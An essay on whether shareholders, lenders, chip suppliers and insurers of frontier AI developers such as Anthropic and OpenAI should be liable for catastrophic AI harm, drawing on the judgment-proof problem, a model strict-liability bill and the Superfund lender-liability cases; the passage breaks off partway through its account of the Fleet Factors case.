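# Should financiers of frontier AI developers be liable for catastrophic harm?

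## Who finances frontier AI developers, and who is liable today

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They raise very large sums from outsiders. Their financiers are the shareholders who buy stakes in them, the lenders and chip makers who extend them credit, and the insurers who take on part of their risk. When a model contributes to an accident or a crime, the victims can sue the developer, but they normally have no claim against its financiers. Legislatures could change that with a rule of extended liability, which makes a party that deals with the injurer pay for harm the injurer cannot cover. Supporters hope that lenders and investors with their own money at stake would monitor safety, while critics expect them to charge more for capital without doing any monitoring.

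Suppose an attacker uses a model to break into payment systems and power grids, causing $100 billion of damage, and a court holds the developer responsible for all of it. After selling its assets and drawing on its insurance, the developer can pay $20 billion, which leaves $80 billion of unpaid harm. Under present law, most of that loss falls on the people and firms the attack hurt, on their insurers to the extent their policies cover it, and on taxpayers if the government steps in. The attacker is also liable, but few attackers could pay that much. The developer's financiers owe nothing beyond what they have already put in.

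Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning for the backlash to a large incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water.

The $20 billion is more of a stipulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's funds at $131 billion before it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. The company then raised about $91.6 billion from the listing and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Those funds would cover a $100 billion judgment, but much of the money is already committed. Souissi (2026), in *L'IPO d'Anthropic*, counts about $901 billion of commitments to buy computing power, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic, which the stock market values at $1.5 trillion, could also sell new shares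 to pay a judgment, if investors still wanted them just after its model had helped to take down the grid. A smaller developer, or one responsible for a larger disaster, could still owe more than it can pay, as in the hypothetical.

### What the financiers hold and what they can see

The largest outside stakes belong to technology companies that also sell the developers their computing power. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% at the listing. Neither stake carries voting rights. Amazon is also a creditor, because it holds convertible notes, a form of debt that can be exchanged for shares. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity.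 Sales through cloud marketplaces, mainly those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic says these partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

Anthropic acknowledges that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and may learn about its operations. But none of the terms that Lichtenberg reports entitles them to see the results of tests for dangerous capabilities before a model is released.

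OpenAI is private, and much of what outsiders know about its ownership comes from its shareholders' financial reports. At the end of 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI and had paid in $11.7 billion of a promised $13 billion, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Microsoft's quarterly report. OpenAI has sold more shares since, so Microsoft's percentage has probably fallen. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, held equity and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025.

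In *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced in February that it would bring its total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion, for a stake of about 13%. It made the last $10 billion payment on 1 October with money from bonds it had sold in September, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). The buyers of those bonds therefore finance OpenAI indirectly, and it is hard to see how they would learn anything about its safety practices.

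Venture capital firms and sovereign wealth funds (which invest for a state) typically invest through private funding rounds. They often bargain for financial information and sometimes for a board seat, so they can ask questions that a buyer on the stock exchange cannot. Public shareholders see what the company publishes, which can include safety matters. For example, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective buyers it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress that AI has dramatically accelerated.

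A shareholder who dislikes such news can do little except sell. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each publicly traded share has one vote, while a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the board.

Chip suppliers have also become lenders. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. The interest is added to the debt each quarter, so Broadcom's exposure grows for as long as the notes are outstanding.

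Other lenders finance developers indirectly. Banks and bond funds lend to the companies that build data centres and rent them to developers, and they assess the building, the chips and the tenant's credit. Little is publicly known about who lends against Anthropic's chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion, kept off the company's balance sheet, which its arrangers were dividing among several lenders. Insurers differ from other financiers because their business is paying for other people's accidents. They can question applicants before selling them a policy, though some have begun to exclude AI from their standard cover.

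Financiers of this size attach conditions to their money, and the publicly visible ones are commercial. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and other backers' terms depend on how many chips arrive. Rijo notes that Anthropic redacted large parts of the contracts, so there may also be safety conditions that outsiders cannot read.

### Why victims cannot collect from them

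Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. Amazon had put about $18 billion into Anthropic by the time of the listing, when its stake was worth about $161 billion. A catastrophe that destroyed Anthropic would wipe out that stake, which gives Amazon a reason to care whether one happens. But Amazon would lose the same amount whether the damage came to $2 trillion or $20 trillion, because as a shareholder it would not have to pay for the damage itself.

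A secured creditor has a claim on specific property, such as a warehouse of chips, and is repaid from that property before other creditors get anything from it. Unsecured creditors divide what remains in proportion to their claims. American bankruptcy law generally treats accident victims as unsecured creditors, along with bondholders and unpaid suppliers.

The ranking of creditors affects how much harm goes unpaid. If the hypothetical developer has $30 billion of assets and owes a bank $10 billion on a secured loan, the bank is paid first and $20 billion remains. If the victims, with claims of $100 billion, are the only other creditors, they get all of it. If cloud suppliers also have $50 billion of unsecured claims for broken contracts, the victims and suppliers each collect about 13 cents on the dollar. The victims then receive $13.3 billion, and unpaid harm rises from $80 billion to $86.7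 billion.

Something similar could happen at Anthropic, which has committed to pay at least $231 billion to Google and Amazon, two of its largest shareholders. If Anthropic went bankrupt, they could compete with the victims for its assets, at least for the part of that sum they could not recoup by renting the computing capacity to someone else.

Limited liability does not always protect financiers. Courts occasionally disregard the company form when an owner has abused it, and a financier is liable for its own wrongful acts. Plaintiffs have already sued Google and Microsoft alongside chatbot developers with which they had financial ties. But supplying money alone does not ordinarily make a financier liable.

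### What the developer itself owes

Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already applies to developers. Its default standard is negligence, which means that whoever fails to take reasonable care pays for the resulting harm. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts judge care by looking at safety statutes and at what the rest of the industry does. In one of their examples, which is close to the hypothetical, a company releases a model without checking carefully how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think it plausible that the company is liable under existing law.

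Under strict liability, people are liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. In many places, a tiger's owner is liable if it mauls someone, no matter how good the fence was. Courts apply the same standard to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas.

The two standards differ in their effect on how much of an activity people undertake. Suppose that a model released with every reasonable precaution still has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, and two such models double it. A careful developer pays none of this under negligence, so it has no reason on that account to hold back the second model. Under strict liability it expects to pay $10 million a year for each, and releases the second only if the model is worth more than that to it. The distinction matters for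 financiers because many of them cannot judge a developer's care, while all of them affect how much it can build. (The sum assumes that the developer can pay the $10 billion. If it is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full, either standard loses some of its force.)

It is unsettled how far any of this applies in practice. Courts usually excuse a defendant for harm it could not foresee, and they may decide that a criminal's misuse of a model relieves the defendant of responsibility. Some have protected gun makers even from liability for foreseeable misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges are slow to classify new activities as abnormally dangerous and sometimes reduce "enormous" liability because they consider it unfair. Most American courts that have faced the question have not treated software as a product, so the stricter parts of product liability law have not applied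 to it. Purely financial losses, which cyberattacks cause in large amounts, are harder to recover than losses from injury or property damage.

Victims also need evidence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI companies' secrecy about testing and safety measures makes responsibility hard to establish.

### Liability in place of regulation

These uncertainties matter more in 2026 because the Trump administration has made liability its preferred answer to AI risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both hold that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Bessent told AI companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). On 9 October the administration's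 AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents at once and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences.

Legal experts told Eastland that current law may be too weak for this purpose. Few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or how responsibility is divided between the developer and the customer who instructed the agent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that members of Congress are drafting bills. The European Union is further along, with strict product liability rules that take effect on 9 December 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

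The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus wants developers to be liable but rejects the administration's inference that liability makes regulation unnecessary. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) argues that liability achieves little unless somebody first adapts the law to AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues would also favor regulation if they had to choose, partly because a company cannot pay more in damages than it has, so the threat of damages cannot induce proper care against a larger harm. Extended liability is one attempt to meet this objection, which applies fully to the $100 billion attack.

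### A strict-liability bill, and whether it reaches any financier

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written the most developed proposal for strict liability for catastrophes, a template for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). Tsalidis (2026) published the draft on 24 July in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. The act would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage in twelve months, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The attack on payment systems and power grids would qualify as a disruption of critical infrastructure even if most of the losses were financial.

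All the developers whose work led to the model would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that developer would then have to recover the others' shares. If the attacker's model was derived from a richer company's model, that company might cover the $80 billion. But it would pay as a developer rather than as a financier, and many models are not derived from a richer company's model.

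Kahn lists three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The second clearly applies to this draft, which makes a company that releases a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it) liable for foreseeable catastrophes from any derivative for five years. A company cannot recall released weights, so it may be safer for the company never to release them. The third presumably assumes that a developer who must pay for harm no matter who deploys its model would rather deploy the model itself, and monitor it, than sell access to a bank or a hospital. These drawbacks have to be weighed against the benefit of safer models, and nobody has measured either for AI. The first objection is harder to answer because it depends on what happens when the developer runs out of money.

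The definitions settle that point. A "frontier AI developer" is a company that has conducted or directed a very large training run (the draft suggests more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations) and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The term also covers anyone who controls such a company, or is under common control with it, through "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. It expressly excludes passive investors and lenders without that authority. Amazon and Google, which hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, would appear to fall outside the definition, as would Broadcom and everyone who bought the stock on the Nasdaq. The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case because it controls OpenAI, but control of a board is not obviously day-to-day management.

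Supplying computing power does not by itself create liability, because a separate section exempts cloud and infrastructure providers that do not direct or materially shape the model. The companion draft, Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would authorize joint and several liability "across the AI value chain", which might cover a cloud company that resells a model. If so, the company would be liable for selling the model, not for financing the developer.

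The test of managerial authority inadvertently encourages investors to leave evaluations and release dates entirely to the developer, since they avoid liability by doing so and risk it by insisting on a say. The draft also doesn't require developers to carry insurance or keep assets in reserve, so victims of the $100 billion attack would still collect only $20 billion, even though they would find it easier to win their case.

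One clause might reduce that figure. To stop developers from passing their losses on to customers, the draft voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify one for liability under the Act. A liability insurance policy is such a contract, and the draft makes no exception for insurance. A court might well exempt insurance because of the clause's purpose, but the literal wording would void the promise of the insurer, the only financier that had agreed in advance to pay.

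## Why a developer's own liability may not deter catastrophe

If victims can collect only $20 billion from a developer, their lawsuits can cost it no more than that. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the classic account of how such a limit affects the incentive to avoid accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats a judgment of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed that people and companies in this position tend to take too little care and engage in too much risky activity.

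In the underlying model, an injurer spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm L. Society's best level of care minimizes x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer that is liable for every accident it causes but has only y to pay with, where y is less than L, minimizes x + p(x)y if it considers only average outcomes. Each reduction in the probability of an accident is therefore worth less to the injurer than to society, so it spends too little on care, or nothing if y is small enough.

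Suppose a safeguard costing $200 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the $100 billion attack from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year, more than it costs. But a developer with only $20 billion to lose would save an average of just $100 million a year (0.5% of $20 billion), so it does not buy the safeguard. The safeguard would save the developer money only if the developer had more than $40 billion to lose.

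Beard found an exception in 1990, which *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) summarizes. A company may take too much care if it pays for the care with money that victims would otherwise have collected. In this example, victims would have collected that money only in the 0.5% of years that end in disaster, so the effect reduces the safeguard's cost to the developer by about $1 million a year, which is too little to change the decision.

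The limit also distorts the decision whether to release the model. Suppose the release earns the developer $500 million a year and benefits nobody else. Even with the safeguard, the release costs society $700 million a year ($200 million for the safeguard and $500 million in expected harm), so the model should not be released. The developer releases it anyway, without the safeguard, because it expects to pay $200 million a year in damages and keep $300 million. Real models also benefit their users, which can make a dangerous release worthwhile. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

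Negligence does better than strict liability here, at least in encouraging care. Under strict liability, a developer with $30 billion saves $150 million a year by installing the safeguard, because it still has to pay for the attacks that the safeguard fails to prevent. If courts held the developer liable only for omitting the safeguard, it would install the safeguard, because doing so would remove its entire expected liability of $300 million. Shavell proves more generally that injurers need fewer assets to have enough reason to take proper care under negligence than under strict liability, and that the amount they need under negligence is less than the harm they could cause.

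Strict liability gives developers less reason to take care when they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, which is a problem for the Future of Life Institute's draft. But the advantage of negligence depends on courts knowing afterwards which safeguard a careful developer would have installed. Victims would also have to show that the safeguard was missing, which is difficult because developers are secretive.

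### Could the largest developers pay?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered whether AI companies could survive a loss of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout thought that a sudden $20 billion bill would plausibly bankrupt Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, and smaller start-ups, though Anthropic had the best chance of raising more money. Trout was unsure about OpenAI, because its backers might invest more after a disaster or might rush to sell, which could quickly force it into bankruptcy.

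That assessment no longer applies to Anthropic. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $122 billion of cash and short-term investments before the listing (Mowshowitz's figure was $9 billion higher), and the share sales in November brought the total to about $240 billion. That would cover the damage from the $100 billion attack, so Anthropic would have a financial reason to buy the $200 million safeguard if it expected courts to hold it liable.

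But Trout chose $20 billion because of what insurers can cover, and an accident could do more harm than that. If the harm is $1 trillion, the same reduction in risk is worth $5 billion a year to society but only $1.2 billion to a developer with $240 billion. The developer would turn down a safeguard that cost more than $1.2 billion a year, even though society would benefit from any that cost less than $5 billion. Victims would also get less than the full $240 billion, because suppliers would claim a share.

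Insurance does little to raise the limit. In Shavell's model, a company that cares only about average outcomes buys no cover if its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause. Without the safeguard, full cover against the $100 billion attack would cost at least $1 billion a year. The developer with $20 billion expects to lose only $200 million a year if uninsured, so $800 million of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims.

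A developer would also struggle to find an insurer able to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident (Mercer, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Anthropic adds that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Too big to be insured?*).

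Companies put warnings in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so Anthropic's warning is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. But other figures support Anthropic's claim about insurers' capacity. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which must cover every hurricane, fire and lawsuit they insure against. Trout also considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude failures of critical infrastructure, which could leave much of the damage from an attack on the power grid uncovered.

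The insurance developers have bought looks small by comparison. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and sources disputed even that figure. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

### What a trillion-dollar valuation adds

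Anthropic's shareholders have far more than $240 billion to lose, because their shares are worth $1.5 trillion. If an accident would make those shares worthless, halving a 1% annual chance of one is worth $7.5 billion a year to the shareholders. That is far more than the $200 million safeguard costs, so making financiers liable as well seems unnecessary.

However, victims cannot collect a company's market value, which is the total price of shares that belong to its shareholders. The company can raise money from its market value only by issuing new shares, and buyers will pay only what they expect those shares to be worth after the accident. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in cash, its future profits are worth $300 billion, and it owes the victims $400 billion. Nobody would buy new shares, because $50 billion of the buyers' money would go to covering the shortfall and they could never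 get it all back. A bankruptcy court could instead give the victims shares in the restructured company, which would be worth whatever value had survived.

A developer's assets might not be worth much after a catastrophe. According to Tully, Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital in the first half of 2026, because it has mostly rented its computing power. Apart from cash, a developer like this owns mainly its models, its brand and what its staff know. Trout notes that these assets are often hard to sell when a company fails, and that employees can leave for a rival because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. In 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit when its board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. There might be no buyer for a model that had just helped bring down a power grid, or the government might forbid anyone to run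 it.

Valuations can also drop by hundreds of billions of dollars without any accident. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people had floated a figure of $2 trillion only weeks earlier.

A fall in a developer's market value hurts shareholders even if victims receive no compensation, so the prospect of one can still deter. But it deters only to the extent that investors expect an accident to cause such a fall. A developer might keep most of its value after an attack that courts and customers blamed on the attacker.

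A high valuation also raises the cost of delay. If installing the safeguard delayed a release, and the delay lowered the company's value by 1%, shareholders would lose $15 billion, twice what a year of lower risk is worth to them. According to Mercer, Anthropic tells investors that holding back a model for more testing could affect its competitive position.

Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem, partly because companies are racing for market share. Trout guesses that Altman, or Elon Musk at xAI, would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. If this guess is right, it also counts against extended liability, because making more people liable for damages would achieve little unless they could overrule the chief executive.

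### Putting assets out of reach

A company can partly choose how much of its wealth victims can reach. Che and Spier call this strategic judgment-proofing, and their main illustration is the New York taxi trade of the 1990s, when taxi and livery accidents rose by 41%. Each cab needed a medallion, a city permit worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed against their medallions, which gave the lender first claim on them, and owners of large fleets often split them into companies with two or three cabs each. A jury awarded $3.2 million to a man permanently disabled in one accident, but he could not collect it and settled for $132,000.

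Che and Spier use an example to work out who pays for such arrangements. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion, earns $200 with the cab and has a one in ten chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, the loan is safe and, by assumption, carries no interest. The entrepreneur keeps the $200 nine times out of ten, or $180 on average, and the victim gets it if there is an accident.

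If the victim ranks ahead of the lender, the victim also gets the medallion, for a total of $500. Because the lender gets nothing after an accident, it charges about 11% interest, which reduces the owner's average to $150. Secured debt therefore makes the owner $30 better off on average, entirely at the victim's expense.

The low interest rate encourages safety, because an owner who stands to lose $200 in an accident has more reason to drive carefully than one who, after paying more interest, stands to lose $167. Che and Spier find that secured debt improves care for this reason, as long as the amount borrowed is fixed. But the owner can also borrow against the cab's earnings and take the money out as a dividend. An accident victim then gets nothing, and the owner has little reason to be careful.

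Selling an asset puts wealth beyond victims' reach only if the money then leaves the company. If the company keeps the cash, victims can seize that instead of the asset. Schwarcz made this point in 1999 against the view that such financing would destroy the liability system.

Anthropic has financed some of its chips in a similar way, though nothing suggests that it did so to avoid liability. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them back to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic failed, anyone it had harmed would ordinarily have no claim on those chips.

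A developer could release its riskiest models through a subsidiary with little money of its own. Limited liability would ordinarily protect the parent, though the Future of Life Institute's draft would make the parent liable if it ran the subsidiary's day-to-day work on models.

How often companies do this is uncertain, and the two studies that Che and Spier cite point in opposite directions. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) found a 20% increase in the number of small corporations between 1967 and 1980, and argued that large companies were handing their hazardous work to small ones. Brooks (2002) found that when oil companies' liability for spills rose, they brought more of the work in-house, perhaps because they needed to control how carefully it was done. Anthropic does not seem to be judgment-proofing itself, since a company that wanted to leave nothing for victims would not keep $240 billion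 in cash. But it will hold much less once it has paid for its computing power, unless its profits grow to match.

### How much the financiers' money could add

A developer with $20 billion could pay for a $10 billion accident itself, so extending liability to its financiers would add nothing to what victims receive. After a $100 billion attack, the developer could pay only $20 billion, and the other $80 billion could come from its financiers. Some harm is too large for anyone to pay for.

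The table applies the safeguard example to each case, on the assumption that the financiers' money would raise the total available to $1 trillion. That figure may be too high, because Amazon's and Google's market values are no easier to collect than Anthropic's, and an accident that discredited AI would reduce them too.

| Harm | Expected harm the safeguard prevents each year | Yearly saving to the developer alone | Yearly saving to the developer and its financiers, if all are liable |
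|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion: the developer can pay | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion: the developer and its financiers can pay | $500 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| $20 trillion: nobody can pay | $100 billion | $100 million | $5 billion |

In the $100 billion case, extended liability could compensate the victims in full. Spending $200 million on the safeguard would also save the developer and its financiers a combined $500 million a year, so together they would want it. But financiers do not install safeguards, and Shavell expects extended liability to reduce risk only to the degree that those who bear it have their own assets at stake and can control the injurer's conduct. Amazon and Google have the assets, but their shares in Anthropic carry no votes.

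After a $20 trillion disaster, the victims could recover at most 5% of their losses, and nothing if the courts had stopped working or nobody was left to sue. The threat of losing everything would still give the developer and its financiers some reason to reduce the risk beforehand. With $1 trillion at stake, they would be willing to spend up to $5 billion a year to halve it. That is fifty times what the developer would spend alone, but only a twentieth of what the reduction is worth to society.

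Liability for smaller accidents can also help prevent catastrophes, where the same precautions guard against both. Trout argues that reducing the risk of catastrophes short of extinction should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. For example, good security around a model's weights keeps out thieves who would use the model to steal money as well as those who would use it to build a weapon.

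Other precautions reduce harm only in the worst cases, so the prospect of paying for smaller accidents gives a developer no extra reason to take them. Blocking the few requests that could help someone start a pandemic may be one such precaution. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its most capable models have shown abilities that could help people develop biological weapons. Anthropic also concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them before.

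Deterrence has to come mostly from something other than compensation when nobody can pay for the harm. Shavell notes that fear of prison can deter people with too little money to lose, and that regulators can require safeguards before any harm occurs. Courts could also impose punitive damages for near misses, while the developer can still pay.

Even without liability, executives and investors have a reason to be careful, because a large enough disaster would harm them and their families too. This risk has not stopped the race to build advanced AI so far. Trout observes that the industry's leaders describe advanced AI as an existential matter and appear to believe that whoever builds it first will decide humanity's future. Someone who believes that may see losing the race as the greater danger.

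## The Superfund dispute over lenders who finance polluters

A law that makes financiers liable has to define how much control over a company makes them liable. American courts worked on that question in toxic waste cases in the 1980s and early 1990s. Most of the defendants had lent to small businesses that went bankrupt and left leaking drums behind.

The dispute concerned the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA), commonly called Superfund. Erdevig (1991), in *Lenders and environmental policies*, traces the Act to the discovery that the community of Love Canal, in upstate New York, stood on an abandoned dump. Under the Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up a site with money from a federal fund, the Superfund, and then sue the responsible parties to get the money back. Those parties are the site's present owners and operators,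 those at the time of the dumping, whoever arranged the disposal, and the hauliers who chose the site.

Their liability is strict. It is also retroactive, covering waste dumped before 1980, and joint and several where nobody can divide the harm among those responsible, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief For The United States In Opposition* (1990) explains. A present owner is liable even for waste that was already in the ground when it bought the land, unless it made proper inquiries beforehand and had no reason to suspect the waste was there.

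As a result, a bank that counted as an owner could owe a cleanup bill larger than its loan. Until then, Erdevig observes, the most a bank could lose when a borrower defaulted was the loan and the cost of trying to collect it.

Congress had not meant to treat every mortgage lender as an owner. But in Maryland and twelve other states, a lender technically held title until the borrower repaid the mortgage, according to Northrop (1986), in *United States v. Maryland Bank & Trust Co*. Representative Harsha introduced the secured-creditor exemption to protect such lenders. It covers anyone who, "without participating in the management" of a facility, "holds indicia of ownership primarily ..." in it. The lender must prove that it qualifies. Congress defined neither "indicia of ownership" nor "participating in the management", and judges disagreed about how broadly to read each phrase.

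### Indicia of ownership

Indicia of ownership are outward signs that someone owns a thing, such as a deed, and it does not take much to have them. In a later case, the Eleventh Circuit (the federal appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama) saw no need to decide who had held title to a piece of land under state law. The defendant had held indicia of ownership either way, which was enough to make it potentially liable.

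It was harder to say when a lender held them "primarily" as security. While the borrower still owes the money, a bank with a deed clearly holds it for that purpose. If the borrower defaults, the bank can foreclose, usually by forcing a sale of the property. The bank is often the highest bidder, and it then owns the property outright and has no mortgage left to protect.

In *United States v. Mirabile*, Newcomer (1985) became the first judge to rule on what the exemption allows a lender to do. American Bank and Trust had a mortgage on a paint factory in Phoenixville, Pennsylvania, which closed in December 1980. The bank made the winning bid at a sheriff's sale the following August and assigned its bid to Anna and Thomas Mirabile four months later. During those four months, it boarded up the windows, changed the locks, asked what it would cost to dispose of the drums on the site and showed buyers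 around. The government later sued the Mirabiles for the cost of the cleanup, and they sued the factory's lenders. Newcomer dismissed the claims against the bank because it had foreclosed to protect its loan and had never tried to run the factory.

*Maryland Bank & Trust* had the opposite outcome. Herschel McLeod had allowed the dumping of hazardous waste on a 117-acre farm in 1972 or 1973. In 1980 the bank lent McLeod's son $335,000 to buy the farm. The son soon stopped paying, and in May 1982 the bank bought the land at the foreclosure sale for $381,500. A year later the son told county health officials about the waste. The EPA gave the bank a chance to clean it up, but the bank declined, so the agency removed 237 drums and 1,180 tons of soil for about $551,700.

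Northrop held the bank liable for that sum. He reasoned that the bank was protecting an investment, because its mortgage had ended at the foreclosure sale and it had owned the farm for nearly four years since. He also worried that an exempt bank could buy a polluted property cheaply, because other bidders would fear the cleanup bill, then wait for taxpayers to clean it and sell it at a profit. CERCLA would then become "an insurance scheme for financial institutions", even though they could have protected themselves by investigating before they lent.

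This bank had some reason to investigate, since it knew that the elder McLeod ran a rubbish business on the farm, though the record does not show when it found out. But a federal agency, the Farmers Home Administration, had guaranteed 90% of the loan, so the bank stood to lose little from an ordinary default. The cleanup bill exceeded the entire loan by more than $200,000.

The two decisions are compatible if the exemption depends on how quickly the lender sells, and Northrop distinguished *Mirabile* partly on that ground. The First Circuit's *Waterville Industries, Inc. v. Finance Authority of Maine* (1993) supports this reading. A state agency that had guaranteed a textile mill's loans ended up owning the mill when the financing collapsed, and it kept the exemption because it acted promptly to get rid of the property.

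### Participating in the management

Two other lenders to the paint factory had never owned it, so their liability depended on how closely they had been involved in running it. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, had lent $150,000 on conditions that limited executives' pay and required its consent to dividends. Its regulations required it to give borrowers management help, but nobody could show that it had given any. Newcomer dismissed the claims against the agency.

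Mellon Bank was a closer case. One loan officer, from a bank that Mellon had since absorbed, sat on the factory's advisory board and gave general financial advice, which did not make Mellon liable. Another visited about once a week. Witnesses said this officer decided which orders the factory filled first and insisted on changes to manufacturing and on reassigning staff. Newcomer thought the evidence against Mellon was thin but sent its case to trial.

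Newcomer drew the distinction between finance and operations from the word "facility". A lender is exempt only if it does not manage a facility, which CERCLA defines as a physical thing such as a building, a pit or a storage container. Newcomer therefore held that a lender loses protection by taking part in production or waste disposal, but not merely by having the financial power to control how a borrower handles waste.

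Newcomer recognized the case for a broader rule. Polluters were often "elusive, defunct, or otherwise judgment proof", so suing their lenders would help the government recover its costs and might lead to better management of the sites. But Newcomer concluded that the choice belonged to Congress. Newcomer also limited the ruling to lenders whose borrowers produce hazardous waste as a by-product, and suggested that a different test might suit lenders to companies whose sole business is disposing of it. A frontier developer is arguably closer to the second kind of borrower, because the models that could cause a catastrophe are its main product.

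Some financiers are both shareholders and lenders, as Amazon is at Anthropic. Erdevig describes a 1989 case, *United States v. Nicolet*, in which a British company, T&N, had owned all of a polluter's stock and also held a mortgage on its site. The court refused to dismiss the government's claim that T&N, as a mortgage holder, had taken part in management. T&N later agreed to carry out the cleanup.

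### Fleet Factors and the capacity to influence

In 1976 Swainsboro Print Works, a cloth printer in Georgia, signed a factoring agreement with Fleet Factors, a finance company. Fleet advanced the printer money against its customers' unpaid bills and took a security interest in its plant, equipment and inventory. The printer filed for bankruptcy in 1979 but kept operating. Early in 1981 Fleet stopped lending because the printer owed it more than the unpaid bills seemed to be worth, and the plant closed on 27 February.

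In 1982 Fleet foreclosed on inventory and equipment, though not on the building, and hired a liquidator, Baldwin, to auction them. After the auction it let a salvage firm, Nix, take the remaining machinery in return for leaving the place "broom clean". When EPA inspectors arrived in January 1984, they found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos. The cleanup cost nearly $400,000, and the government sued Fleet and the printer's two owners, who had also managed it.

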